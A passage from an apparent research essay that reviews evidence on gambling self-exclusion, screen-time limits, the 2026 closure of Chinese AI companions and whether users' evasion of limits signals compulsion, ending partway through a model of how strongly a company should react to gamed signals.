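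Marketing reaches people during and after their exclusion. Some clients of counsellors received birthday offers from betting companies while excluded, and some people got notifications from apps they hadn't deleted. One company emailed gambling promotions to about 170 customers shortly after their exclusions ended, which the law allowed.

In Britain, people who leave the licensed market often see advertising aimed at them. The Gambling Commission, the British regulator, reports in *Illegal online gambling* that 9% of 1,007 online gamblers had at some point joined GAMSTOP, the national self-exclusion register for online gambling. Among those with the most severe gambling problems, 38% had joined. In focus groups, self-excluded people often said they had kept gambling and had mainly found illegal sites through search engines. They also described advertisements that promoted sites for being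 outside GAMSTOP, and phone calls that continued after they changed their numbers.

One woman, called Harriet by the Gambling Commission, had two months left on her exclusion when she went looking for somewhere to play slots. She then began getting emails from other illegal sites, and used those sites too. She sought out the first site herself, but the later breaches are harder to attribute to her alone. Another woman in the research said that being contacted felt "like someone had reached into my new life". The focus groups show how people reach these sites during an exclusion, but not how often it happens.

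### Benefits despite breaches

Breach rates may understate how well self-exclusion works, because they count a single breach the same as a return to nightly gambling. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* (Lischer, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) instead looked at how much people gambled, using three surveys of casino customers in Switzerland at six-month intervals. Of the 242 who completed all three, 33 were excluded throughout, 76 for part of the time and 133 never. Most exclusions were voluntary, but casinos imposed some.

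These are the averages for the 33 people who stayed excluded. The questions covered the previous six months, so the first survey mostly describes their gambling before the exclusion.

| | First survey | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to Swiss casinos per month | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Licensed online games, times per month | 9.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Foreign online games, times per month | 5.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
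| Problem gambling score (0–20) | 4.97 | 3.58 | 2.79 |

The third row fell along with the first two, whereas it would have risen if exclusion had simply moved people's gambling abroad. But it also fell among people who were never excluded, so exclusion may not have caused the drop. Average problem scores started almost exactly at 5, the threshold for probable pathological gambling, and ended well below it. The number of people who spent at least 1,000 francs a month fell from 19 of the 33 to 9, though 7 people did not answer the last time.

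Breaches were still common. A year later, 10 of the 33 were using unlicensed online games, down from 18 at the start, and only 4 had stopped gambling altogether. An operator or regulator that counted only breaches would have classed the 10 who used unlicensed games as failures, even if some were gambling much less.

The comparison group doesn't show how much of the improvement came from exclusion. People tend to exclude themselves when their gambling is at its worst, and many would have improved somewhat anyway. The people who were never excluded started with an average problem score of only 1.26, so they had little room to improve. Those who stayed excluded for the whole year may also have been the most determined to stop. Lischer and colleagues wanted 80 excluded gamblers but got 33. The pandemic also closed Swiss casinos twice during the study, though the researchers asked participants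 to disregard the closures.

Tjernberg and colleagues interviewed 15 Spelpaus users in 2023 and heard about similar benefits. Six of the 15 had gambled on foreign sites while excluded. Many nevertheless described feeling calmer and more in control of their lives, and some had steadier finances or better relations with their families. One man said he could relax because he had handed control to something else. Another had returned to betting after his exclusion, but he bet smaller amounts and took a few days off when he felt it was becoming too much.

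A woman in the study warned that Spelpaus gives "a little bit of a false sense of security" to people who gamble on other sites. Moving to other sites can also make each bet riskier. Harriet had trouble withdrawing money from the illegal sites she used, and saw her winnings change while she was playing. A register may therefore reduce gambling overall but leave the people who get around it less protected than before.

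The interviews also suggest that people don't always self-exclude because they want to stop. One man had failed to get debt relief because he hadn't excluded himself for a year, and he expected to need a 12-month exclusion before he applied again. A woman had self-excluded partly to keep a relative from gambling on her accounts. The man's case is nearly the reverse of a performed endorsement, since the authorities reward people for showing that they want to quit. If many people join the register for such reasons, it will be a less reliable sign of who is struggling.

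### After the Chinese companions closed

The closest thing to a large test of displacement with AI came on 15 July 2026, when China's rules on companion services took effect. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the country's most popular assistants, withdrew their custom companions that day. Because they withdrew them from everyone, no user could have kept a companion by appearing less dependent, so the displacement that followed can't show how people game a signal.

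Users could still move to other companion services. *When AI Companions Disappear*, a study of the closures, notes that these kept operating with some adjustments to comply with the rules.

Moving a companion was harder than opening another account. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao let users view and export their chat histories until 15 October. Doubao also directed them to Maoxiang, a companion app from the same company. But according to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*, neither Doubao nor Qwen offered a way to transfer a character's accumulated memory to another product, so a user could keep the text of two years of conversation and still have to start again with a companion that had no memory of it.

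Fu (2026), in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, reports that many people tried to bring their AI partners back by uploading their chat histories to other apps. Others uninstalled the apps in protest or urged fellow users to call the authorities.

Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes four users whom the same closure affected differently. Li, a postgraduate who had once chatted with her companion for more than five hours a day, built similar characters on other platforms, but all of them fell short. Chen had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a companion based on her ex-boyfriend, in what the article calls an addiction. She moved her data to Maoxiang and then paid to build another version of him elsewhere, but it never felt the same. She said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the feature back.

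Tang had used her characters to develop stories. She tried Maoxiang, disliked the advertisements and how the AI fell out of character, and more or less gave up. Wang, who had relied on her companion for advice late at night, said her life had become boring. The article mentions no replacement.

Chen went to more trouble than Tang, as one would expect if compulsive users are more willing to put in the effort of moving. But two people are too few to establish that, and Li, who did not describe her use as an addiction, also kept searching. Journalists were more likely to hear from people who were upset than from those who found a replacement they liked, or who stopped and didn't mind.

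The closures suggest that leaving an AI companion is harder than leaving a gambling site. A companion's value depends partly on what it remembers, while a slot machine works much the same wherever someone plays it. In the earlier model, this raises *k*, the burden of hiding, for anyone who would have to leave a companion behind. The burden would shrink if services made memories easy to transfer, and it is already low for someone who uses an assistant mainly for general conversation. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed had moved their companions anyway, and no company can observe a companion that runs on a user's own computer.

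Nobody has published a count of how many Chinese users moved. Doubao had more than 8 million custom characters in May 2024, but some users had more than one, and no newer figure is available. Doubao's own records wouldn't provide a count either, because a user who found another companion that night and one who went to bed early would both have stopped chatting. If Li moved to a new service after two years of heavy use, that service's records would show a first-time user.

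## Overriding and loosening one's own screen-time limits

Self-excluded gamblers who want to bet again usually have to find a site that doesn't check the register. Someone who limits her own screen time can get around the limit more easily, often by pressing a button on the phone that enforces it. Because she set the limit herself, it is hard to say whose wishes she is going against. The evidence on how people do this comes from phones, social media and video games, not from AI assistants, but Claude's users can schedule reminders for themselves and dismiss them in much the same way.

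### Schelling on self-command

The economist Thomas Schelling's essay *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) suggests that people often behave as if they were two people who take turns being in charge. One wants healthy lungs and the other wants a cigarette, and both are sincere. They can't negotiate because they are never present at the same time. But the one in charge first can make things harder for the other, for instance by throwing out the cigarettes before bed or putting the alarm clock across the room.

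Frankfurt's unwilling addict has two conflicting desires at once and sides with one of them. Schelling's smoker is more like a user who says at three in the afternoon that she wants to stop and at midnight that she doesn't. Schelling thought it was often hard to say which of the two wishes an outsider should support, and he didn't assume that the earlier one was always right.

The later self acts last, so a limit set by the earlier self has to restrict what the later self can do or make breaking the limit less attractive. One of Schelling's examples is a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addiction. Patients could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the clinic, which would send it if a random test found cocaine. *Ulysses in Cyberspace* (Lyngs, 2019) uses the older example of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he asked to be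 untied. Lyngs examined 367 apps and browser extensions for digital self-control and notes that some try hard to make their blocks impossible to override.

### Why people choose limits they can undo

An override button can be useful even on a limit meant to restrain someone's later self, because people can't always tell in advance which nights they will have a good reason to continue.

Suppose a woman wants to stop chatting at eleven. On eight of the next ten nights, stopping then would leave her 1 unit better off each night. On the other two she has a deadline, and being locked out would leave her 5 units worse off each time.

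| Limit | Nights she rightly stops | Deadline nights lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout with no override | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| Override, and she gives in on 3 of the 8 nights | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Override, and she gives in on 7 of the 8 nights | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A limit she can override is better for her than a lockout, even if she ignores it on nine nights out of ten, including deadline nights. The lockout would be better only if it did less harm. If losing a deadline night did her 1 unit of harm, the lockout would be worth 6 and the override with three lapses would be worth 5. She could still choose the override by mistake, because she would value it at 7 if she expected to give in only once.

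*The Behavioral Economics of Social Media* reports a six-week trial with 629 people recruited through Facebook. Participants were willing to set these softer, voluntary limits on their apps without incentives. The limits significantly reduced phone and Facebook use, and Facebook use was still lower after a month.

### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how much of a planned cut in screen time people keep when they can postpone their limits. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults who installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, and gave a random 60% of them a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. Any change to a limit took effect the next day.

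When a limit ran out, the phone blocked the app. A fifth of the people with the tool could not override the block until the next day. The rest could "snooze" the limit by waiting 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, depending on their group, and then got as many extra minutes as they asked for. Allcott and colleagues show in their appendix that the snooze screen also reminded people they could change the limit starting the next day. Anyone could give up the limits permanently, and about 4% did.

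Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced use of six tempting apps and app categories, including Facebook, YouTube and web browsers, by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About 89% of people set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks, well after the last survey.

If nobody had snoozed the limits, they would have cut people's total app use by 53 minutes a day from its earlier level, with about 44 of those minutes coming from Facebook, browsers, YouTube and Instagram. Use of all six apps fell by only 22 minutes, so people took back roughly half of what they had planned to give up. Allcott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to snoozing.

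Some of the remaining reduction was time that people with the tool moved to other apps and devices. They spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps, on which they were less likely to set limits, so their total phone use fell by only about 10 minutes a day. By their own estimates, they also spent 4 more minutes a day using the six apps on other devices.

Participants still valued the limits. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, and 58% would have given up some money. Someone who snoozes the limit most evenings can still have good reason to pay for it if, like the woman with the deadlines, she gets some benefit from a limit that often fails.

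The experiment also produced an estimate of how well people foresee their own temptation. In the model, a person planning ahead values *x* hours of use at *u*(*x*), but when the time comes she chooses as if it were worth

*u*(*x*) + *γx*,

where *γ* is the pull of temptation in dollars per hour. Beforehand, she expects a weaker pull.

Allcott and colleagues estimated *γ* in dollars by comparing the effect of the limits with the effect of payment. Separately, they paid people $2.50 for each hour of use they gave up, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. At that rate, cutting use by a full hour would take about $2.68. The limit tool cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in its first three weeks. A charge of about $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect, so *γ* is about $1.09. People with neither the tool nor the payment used the apps for 6.1 minutes a day longer than they had predicted, which corresponds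 to about $0.27 an hour. That is about a quarter of *γ*, so they had foreseen about three quarters of the temptation.

This calculation treats the limits as removing all temptation, although people kept snoozing them. If the limits removed only part of it, *γ* is larger and people foresaw an even bigger share. Either way, most people knew they would be tempted, which helps explain why they wanted limits.

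People probably override limits more in ordinary life than they did in this study. The surveys walked participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and participants earned $25 for finishing the surveys and keeping Phone Dashboard installed. Only about 5% of people in the first survey were already using an app to limit their phone use. In their policy paper *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) say that offering the tool without the guidance would probably have had a smaller effect. They also estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so a limit that suits the average user may suit few individuals.

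### Settings that weaken over time

Besides snoozing limits for an evening, many people weaken the limits themselves. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs et al., 2021) reports this pattern in the logs of more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a tool for reducing time online. Users typically began with demanding interventions and switched to easier ones over time. By the 200th time HabitLab asked them to choose, 73% of 1,240 long-term users chose no intervention.

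However, the most common answer was to have no intervention now and be asked again on the next visit. Someone who had lost interest could have told HabitLab to stop asking. These users seemed to expect to want the harder settings back soon, but then gave the same answer the next time. People who underestimate future temptation would behave like this, because they always expect the next visit to be easier to resist than the current one.

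A more mundane explanation may also be that answering the question again takes only one click, so a user who doesn't know what she wants has little reason to settle on an answer. The 1,240 users had all kept HabitLab long enough to make 200 choices. Others may have removed their limits entirely by uninstalling it when they found it too demanding.

In *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*, Peña--Albert, Ingram and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who had loosened their limits would tighten them again. They studied Detox, an iPhone app that blocks other apps briefly, such as for one minute, after a user-chosen period of continuous use. Of 472 people who checked in with Detox daily, 252 had turned these blocks off or set the period so long that the blocks would never start.

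The researchers invited 138 of the 252 to try a one-minute block after every ten minutes of use, and 63 of them (46%) accepted. Among those who accepted, the share who triggered a block on an average day rose from 30% in the week before to 59% in the week after. It began to fall after about two weeks, and within a month it was no higher than in the group that got no invitation. (The 30% is odd, since these users' blocks were supposed to be inactive, so some of them can't have been as passive as the definition implies.)

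People who accepted and people who refused had given Detox similar answers about how much they wanted to cut down and how often they regretted scrolling, but their behaviour differed. Those who accepted had already been using periods about 22% shorter, and they chose "Chill" as their goal for the day less often (16% of choices, against 26% for those who refused).

Peña--Albert and colleagues conclude that behaviour in the app is a better guide to who is ready for help than stated preferences are. The comparison is a bit unfair, because people stated their preferences when they installed the app, in some cases long before the test. It is also unsurprising that people who already preferred shorter periods would accept a short one. Still, if regret at installation does little to predict who will want a limit months later, an AI company shouldn't rely on a single early answer about a user's goals.

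Loose settings also make overrides less useful as a signal of compulsion, because a user with no active limit has nothing to override. If an AI company treated overrides as failed attempts to stop, users could avoid triggering the signal by setting generous limits or none. More than half of Detox's daily users had done the equivalent, though they had no reason to hide anything.

### Pauses and questions

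Some tools interrupt people each time they open an app instead of setting a daily limit. One of them, one sec, makes users wait a few seconds and then asks whether they still want to continue. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 of its users for six weeks. The users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open an app, and by the sixth week they were trying to open the apps 37% less often than in the first. In a separate online experiment, the option to back out had the strongest effect and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to think about what they were doing did not.

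The 280 participants in the field study had chosen to install one sec, and there was no comparison group. Riedel also developed the app. But a later randomised experiment, the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), tested a version of the same app on 269 teenagers and found similar effects. After two weeks of ordinary use, one group had to wait six seconds whenever they opened a social media app. A second group had to say how long they planned to stay. Every fifth time they opened a social media app, a third group had to say why they were opening it and how they felt.

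Over the next four weeks, time on social media fell by 36% in the group that waited and by 31% in the group that planned. The teenagers who waited backed out 28% of the time. They could back out only after the six seconds had passed, so they weren't just avoiding the wait.

The teenagers adapted to the pause, though. Those who had to wait opened social media 59% less often but stayed 40% longer each time. A company that counted frequent returns as a sign of compulsion would overestimate how much these users had improved.

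Participants got somewhat used to the prompts. In all three groups, people backed out most often on the first day, and the rate then settled a little lower. But the reductions in time spent lasted for the full four weeks. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority warns that this could change over a longer period. It also couldn't check whether participants had connected all their social media apps to one sec.

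The teenagers who planned their time got a second prompt if they reached the limit they had set. To continue, they had to do a small task, such as tracing a pattern or typing random text, and choose a new limit. They continued at 4,336 of 7,675 prompts (56%). Because they reached the limit in only about a tenth of sessions, they deliberately went past it in about 6% of all sessions. On average, they used 27% of the time they had allowed themselves, so staying within a limit doesn't show that the limit restricted them much.

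Asking teenagers for a reason had very little effect, perhaps because the questions appeared only every fifth time. They answered by tapping one of 13 icons for their intentions and one of 12 for their feelings, so the experiment can't show how often people would type an empty answer. But any answer let them in, so they had little reason to think about it. If some answers had led to a longer wait, they would have had a reason to give a performed endorsement instead.

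### Limits that other people set

People seem much less likely to keep a limit that somebody else chose. *Thinking Beyond the Limits of Screen Time*, an Association for Psychological Science column, describes four studies in which Bradley and colleagues asked young adults to limit their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Despite daily reminders, only 1.7% of participants in the fourth study kept to the limit every day, and more than half didn't keep to it on any day. Breaking a limit that almost everyone breaks is therefore almost no evidence of compulsion.

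Parental controls split Schelling's two roles between a parent, who sets the limit, and a child, who looks for a way around it, perhaps by learning the passcode or borrowing a sibling's tablet. The child may never have wanted to stop, so her evasion may reflect a disagreement with her parents rather than a conflict with herself. Lyngs left families out of his thesis partly because limits on children raise wider questions, such as what healthy development requires.

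Companies have also set limits for teenagers, but these are often weak. According to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, TikTok's daily time-limit reminders for teenagers appear to have had minimal effect on their behaviour.

China has gone much further with video games. From November 2019, its rules allowed people under 18 to play online games for 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players have to register under their real names, but a child can get more time by using an adult's account. Tencent, the country's largest games company, responded by adding facial recognition checks for some accounts that play late at night.

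China's 2019 playtime rules don't seem to have reduced heavy play overall. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from about 2.4 billion accounts. They counted an account as heavy in any week when someone used it for more than four hours a day on at least six days. After the rules took effect, an account was 1.14 times as likely to be heavy in a given week as before.

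But the data didn't include players' ages, so Zendle and colleagues couldn't examine minors separately. Suppose 1,000 accounts showed heavy play before the rules, and 100 of them belonged to minors. If the rules cut the minors' heavy accounts to 50 while the adults' rose from 900 to 1,090, the total would be 1,140. That is the same increase the researchers found, even though the rules would have worked very well.

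The study also counted accounts rather than people. If a boy moves his evening games to his grandmother's account, the total stays the same, but in the records he appears to have stopped and she appears to play for five hours a night. If someone used an AI assistant through a borrowed account, the company could miss signs of compulsion in the borrower and wrongly find them in the account's owner.

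### What an override can mean

When the woman with the eleven o'clock limit gives in on three nights and works to a deadline on two, her assistant records five overrides. Only three are lapses, because on those nights she still wanted to stop and didn't. On the other two, she had changed her plan for a good reason. Students who ignore a limit may similarly be organising a group project or checking university emails, according to the Association for Psychological Science column.

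An override can also mean that the limit was a bad one. Someone who set an eleven o'clock limit during a holiday may find it useless once she is back at work and getting home at half past ten. Some limits may even increase use. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, from the newsletter Techno Sapiens, describes a series of experiments in which people who set a time limit generally spent longer on the activity, possibly because they treated the limit as an allowance. In the last experiment, however, people who had to choose a very low limit, between 10 and 40 seconds, spent less time than people with no limit.

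What a person does with the limit afterwards gives some indication of which it was:

| Meaning of the override | What she probably does with the limit |
|---|---|
| Lapse | Keeps it, and overrides it again on another night |
| Plan changed for one night | Keeps it, and rarely overrides it otherwise |
| Plan changed for good | Removes it |
| Badly set limit | Overrides it from the start, then changes it once and keeps to the new one |

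These patterns don't reliably show whether users lapsed or changed their minds. HabitLab's users kept putting off the harder settings, as people who lapse would, but some may have been undecided. Detox's users had mostly removed their limits, which suggests a lasting change of plan, yet nearly half of those who got an invitation agreed to a new limit. Most of the effect wore off within a month, so accepting the invitation may not have reflected a settled decision either.

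In Phone Dashboard, snoozing a limit gave the user more time that evening, but loosening it took effect only the next day. A user who snoozes at 11:30 p.m. may only want another half hour. One who loosens the limit is more likely to have changed her mind about the limit itself, since she gains no extra time that night.

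## Whether evasion is itself evidence of compulsion

A company may want to treat evasion of friction as another sign of compulsion. A user who opens a second account to get around a time limit apparently wants to continue enough to take some trouble over it, and psychiatrists have long treated concealment as a symptom of addiction. But people also evade limits because the company flagged them by mistake, they value their privacy, or they find the friction insulting.

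### Lying as a symptom

Lying to conceal gambling is one of nine criteria for gambling disorder in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. A gambler who meets four of them within a year qualifies for the diagnosis. The manual also proposes nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, which it classes as a condition for further study, and sets the threshold at five. *A New Measurement of Internet Addiction Using Diagnostic Classification Models* lists these criteria, which include deceiving family members, therapists or others about how much one plays.

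The best-known test based on lying is the two-question Lie/Bet screen, first published in 1997. It asks whether someone has ever felt the need to bet more and more money, and whether they have ever had to lie to people important to them about how much they gambled. A yes to either counts as a positive result. In the original study, the screen identified 99% of pathological gamblers and wrongly flagged 9% of the comparison group. That study covered only men, according to *Risk factors, physical and mental health burden*, a German study that used the screen. In *The Lie/Bet Questionnaire for Screening Pathological Gamblers*, Johnson, Hamer and Nora (1998) then tested a sample that included women. The screen identified all 146 pathological gamblers but wrongly flagged 15% of the 277 other people.

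About a third of the people in the follow-up were pathological gamblers, which helps explain why 78% of the positive results were correct. Götestam, Johansson and colleagues (2004), in *Validation of the Lie/Bet Screen for Pathological Gambling*, tested the screen on 2,014 adults and 3,237 adolescents from Norway's general population. The screen again missed few cases, but a smaller share of its positive results were correct. By the full diagnostic criteria, 0.45% of the adults had a probable or emerging gambling problem. When a condition is that rare, a screen that catches everyone who has it and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else is correct in only about 3% of its positive results.

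The screen's accuracy comes from both questions together, so it doesn't show how well lying alone identifies pathological gamblers. *Reliability, Validity, and Classification Accuracy of the DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria* (Stinchfield, McCready and colleagues, 2015), a French study of 161 people seeking addiction treatment, gives some indication. Lying and repeated failure to stop were among the four criteria that best separated pathological gamblers from the rest.

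Lying is a much weaker sign of problems with games and social media. In *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese adolescents aged 12 to 19. Of 81 patients with gaming disorder, 58 had deceived someone about their gaming, but so had 38 of 81 regular gamers without the disorder. For social media, the figures were 57 of 81 patients and 26 of 81 regular users. Deception was the least accurate criterion they tested for either condition. Withdrawal symptoms when they couldn't play distinguished the two groups of gamers far better, occurring in 70 of the patients and 9 of the regular gamers. Psychiatrists diagnosed the patients using a definition that included neither deception nor withdrawal, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

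Other studies of gaming disagree about how well deception identifies disordered gamers. *Symptoms of Internet Gaming Disorder in Youth* describes a Taiwanese study of university students in which it performed poorly, and a Dutch survey of adolescents and young adults in which it was very accurate. Families may explain part of the difference. *Psychometric Properties of the Internet Gaming Disorder Scale–Short-Form (IGDS9-SF)*, a systematic review, notes that parents who live with a heavy gamer usually already know about the gaming, so the child has little to hide. A child whose parents disapprove of all games, however, might lie about playing for just half an hour.

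These criteria also concern lies to other people, usually family. A user who evades an AI company's time limit may have told her husband how much she uses the assistant.

### Other reasons to evade

Medical patients hide things for many reasons unrelated to compulsion. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* reports surveys of two American samples, one with an average age of 36 and the other aged 50 and over. Respondents most often hid that they disagreed with a clinician's recommendation, which 46% of the younger sample and 31% of the older one had done.

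When people withheld something from a clinician, they wanted to avoid being judged or lectured 82% of the time in the younger sample and 64% in the older one. Keeping the information out of their medical records and avoiding a difficult change that the clinician would recommend were each a reason about a third of the time. Avoiding a difficult change is the reason closest to a compulsive user's. People could choose several reasons, and may have come up with some of them afterwards. People in worse health were slightly more likely to withhold something, so concealment was weak evidence that someone needed help.

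Users of AI companions describe similar motives. Lee and colleagues found that fear of judgment was common. One interviewee told relatives, including their adult children, about using AI for business but not about the romance. The interviewee didn't consider the relationship a problem but thought the family might. A clinician who adapted the deception criterion to AI companions could count this concealment as a symptom.

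Some people in the study found the friction demeaning. One survey respondent felt mocked for oversharing, and another said the changes had taken away their ability to manage themselves. Several interviewees thought the restrictions existed to protect companies from liability. Someone who believes that has a reason to get around a restriction even if she could easily stop chatting. Lee and colleagues didn't measure compulsion, so their study can't show whether people with these motives were less compelled than others.

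Gamblers who leave the licensed market also have mixed motives. In December 2024, the Gambling Commission surveyed 2,046 people who had gambled online in the previous four weeks, including 117 who had used illegal sites in that time. The survey asked for their top three considerations in choosing where to gamble:

| Consideration | Share of the 117 |
|---|---|
| Games not available in Britain | 16% |
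| High returns | 15% |
| No age or identity check | 12% |
| Avoiding bans or restrictions from other gambling companies | 12% |
| Avoiding GAMSTOP | 7% |

The GAMSTOP figure is low partly because people who never joined the register had no reason to choose that answer. Some who had joined may also have been reluctant to say so. The Gambling Commission asked about "unlicensed" rather than "illegal" sites because people with experience of gambling problems had warned that "illegal" could make respondents feel stigmatised and less willing to be honest.

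The Gambling Commission describes four kinds of people who use illegal gambling sites, and only the self-excluders are getting round a block they chose. "Skilled advocates" knowingly look for better odds and new games, "social explorers" follow friends' recommendations, and "accidental tourists" come across the sites by chance, often without realising that they are unlicensed. An AI company that learned a user had opened a second account would be similarly unsure why.

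### How much an evasion reveals

Evasion is evidence of compulsion to the extent that compelled users evade more often than others do. In the earlier example, the company flagged 80 compelled users and 90 others. Suppose 60% of the compelled users and 20% of the others evade the friction, and the company detects all of them. The evaders are then 48 compelled users and 18 others, so 73% of them are compelled, compared with 47% of all flagged users. If 60% of both groups evade, the share among evaders is still 47%, so detecting evasion doesn't help the company tell the two groups apart.

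In general, the ratio of compelled users to others among the evaders is

(80 / 90) × (*g_c* / *g_n*),

where *g_c* and *g_n* are now the shares of each group that evade. The studies of gaming, social media and gambling suggest some plausible values:

| Source of the rates | *g_c* | *g_n* | Compelled share of evaders | Compelled share of non-evaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 60% | 20% | 73% | 31% |
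| Invented | 60% | 60% | 47% | 47% |
| Deception about gaming | 72% | 47% | 58% | 32% |
| Deception about social media | 70% | 32% | 66% | 28% |
| Breaches of Spelpaus | 55% | 25% | 66% | 35% |

The last three rows are only analogies, because their rates come from other activities and rely on different definitions of a problem. They suggest that an evasion should raise a company's estimate of the chance that a user is compulsive by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. That might justify asking a user how she feels about her use, but it is weak support for locking her out.

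An evasion reveals even less if the company had little reason for suspicion beforehand. Of all 1,000 users in the example, 10% are compelled. If they are three times as likely as other users to evade, only 25% of evaders are compelled. An evasion can also add little when suspicion is already high. In the 2022 Spelpaus survey by Håkansson and Komzia, about 80% of all self-excluders had at least a moderate risk of gambling problems, compared with 89% of those who had breached their exclusion.

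If evaders are more likely than average to be compelled, users who comply must be less likely, so the company can't treat compliance as neutral. In the table's first row, the 104 flagged users who don't evade have a 31% chance of being compelled, down from 47%. A company that adds friction for evaders therefore has a reason to reduce it for those who comply.

Compliance doesn't prove that someone is free of compulsion, though. A third of the self-excluded patients that Miles and colleagues studied said they hadn't gambled during their exclusion, and all of them had a gambling disorder.

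The calculation also depends on the company seeing every evasion, but the company is most likely to see the clumsy ones. If compelled users are more practised at evading, the company will catch a smaller share of them, and novelists will be overrepresented among the evaders it catches.

### Whose limit it was

Evading a limit is better evidence of compulsion if the user set the limit herself, because she has probably expressed a wish to stop and then acted against it, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. Evading a company's limit shows only that the user wants to continue, which is also true of a willing addict or a novelist with a chapter to finish.

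The same is true of limits set by a parent or a government. A 15-year-old in China who plays an online game for 20 minutes on an ordinary Tuesday breaks the national rules, even if he seldom plays and never wanted to stop. Making a great effort to play may show how strong his desire is. His parents may reasonably worry about that, but it doesn't make him unwilling in Frankfurt's sense.

People sometimes set limits on themselves for reasons other than wanting to stop. One 31-year-old man told Tjernberg and colleagues that he valued Spelpaus because "you can't just change your mind". If he then gambled on a foreign site, he would be breaking a limit he had chosen because it was firm, which is close to Frankfurt's case. The man who needed a 12-month exclusion to apply for debt relief might break the same limit without any inner conflict, yet the two men's entries in the register could look identical.

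A person may also evade a limit because they have changed their mind about it. Suppose a woman sets a limit in March because she thinks her evening chats are a waste of time. By May she is using them to learn Spanish and is happy with them. She no longer thinks they are a waste of time, so getting round the limit isn't a failure of will.

A user who can easily cancel a limit has little reason to evade it after a real change of mind. If she keeps the limit but borrows her sister's account night after night, she probably still wants it, at least in the daytime. People on Spelpaus, however, can't end an exclusion early, so someone who signs up for 12 months and sincerely reconsiders after four has to wait or gamble elsewhere. A breach of Spelpaus is therefore weaker evidence of inner conflict than it first appears, unless the person later excludes herself again. Of the 15 people Tjernberg and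 colleagues interviewed, 11 had used Spelpaus more than once.

A craving can also feel like a change of mind, so the company shouldn't treat a decision that a user makes every night and regrets every morning as settled. But it shouldn't treat a single evasion as proof of compulsion either.

### When evasion becomes a trigger

If a company penalises evasion, users have a reason to hide the evasion too. Suppose the company lengthens the lockout whenever it sees evasion. In the table's first row, it could see 48 compelled users and 18 others evading. If three quarters of those compelled users and a third of the others switch to something less visible, it now sees 12 of each. The compelled share of visible evaders drops from 73% to 50%, barely above the 47% for all flagged users. Visible evasion has also fallen from 66 people to 24, so the company may think its penalty is working.

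Diagnostic criteria can have the same weakness. The psychiatric manual DSM-IV counted crimes committed to pay for gambling as a symptom of pathological gambling. Stinchfield and colleagues write that some people don't admit such crimes because they fear the consequences, and that clinicians report hearing about them only later in treatment. DSM-5 dropped the criterion, mainly because few people reported such crimes and it added little to diagnostic accuracy. Stinchfield and colleagues think the crimes seemed so rare partly because people under-reported them.

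The Lie/Bet screen relies on people admitting that they have lied to someone else about their gambling. They would have much less reason to admit this to a gambling company that used their answers to decide whom to lock out.

Penalties can also produce the behaviour that the company takes as a symptom. Xie and colleagues suggest that in families, adolescents see their parents' concern as control and respond with resistance and avoidance, which makes the parents more anxious. This is an interpretation of what they saw in the clinic, since their study didn't follow families over time. With an AI assistant, a contented user might open a second account only because the company had locked her out of the first. If the company then treats the second account as a sign of compulsion, it is partly measuring the effect of its own lockout.

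People who object openly may suffer most if a company treats resistance as evidence of compulsion. Suppose 40% of the 90 wrongly flagged users complain, along with 20% of the 80 compelled users, who have less reason to. The company would receive 52 complaints, 36 of them from wrongly flagged users. Only 31% of those who complained would be compelled, compared with 47% of all flagged users, so complaining would be evidence against compulsion. If the company treated complaints as resistance and added more friction, it would mostly punish people it had already misjudged. Other wrongly flagged users would learn to keep quiet, and the company would lose one of its few ways to discover its mistakes.

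## Designs that keep the signals informative

A company can keep its signals informative by looking for signs that are harder to fake, or by responding in ways that give users less reason to fake them. The evidence for these designs comes from economic theory, phone limits, gambling rules and a field experiment in Kenya. None of it comes from an AI assistant that acts on signs of compulsion.

### Reacting less than the data would justify

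In Frankel and Kartik's model, a reading carries less information the more strongly the company reacts to it. They also work out how strongly the company should react, assuming it wants to match its response to each user's natural behaviour. The company can fail to do so because it lacks information, users having altered their readings, or because it makes poor use of the information it has.

Let *β* be the amount of friction the company adds for each point by which a user's reading exceeds the average. If natural behaviour and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, the average squared error is

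(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴,

measured against the variation in natural behaviour. The error splits up as follows:

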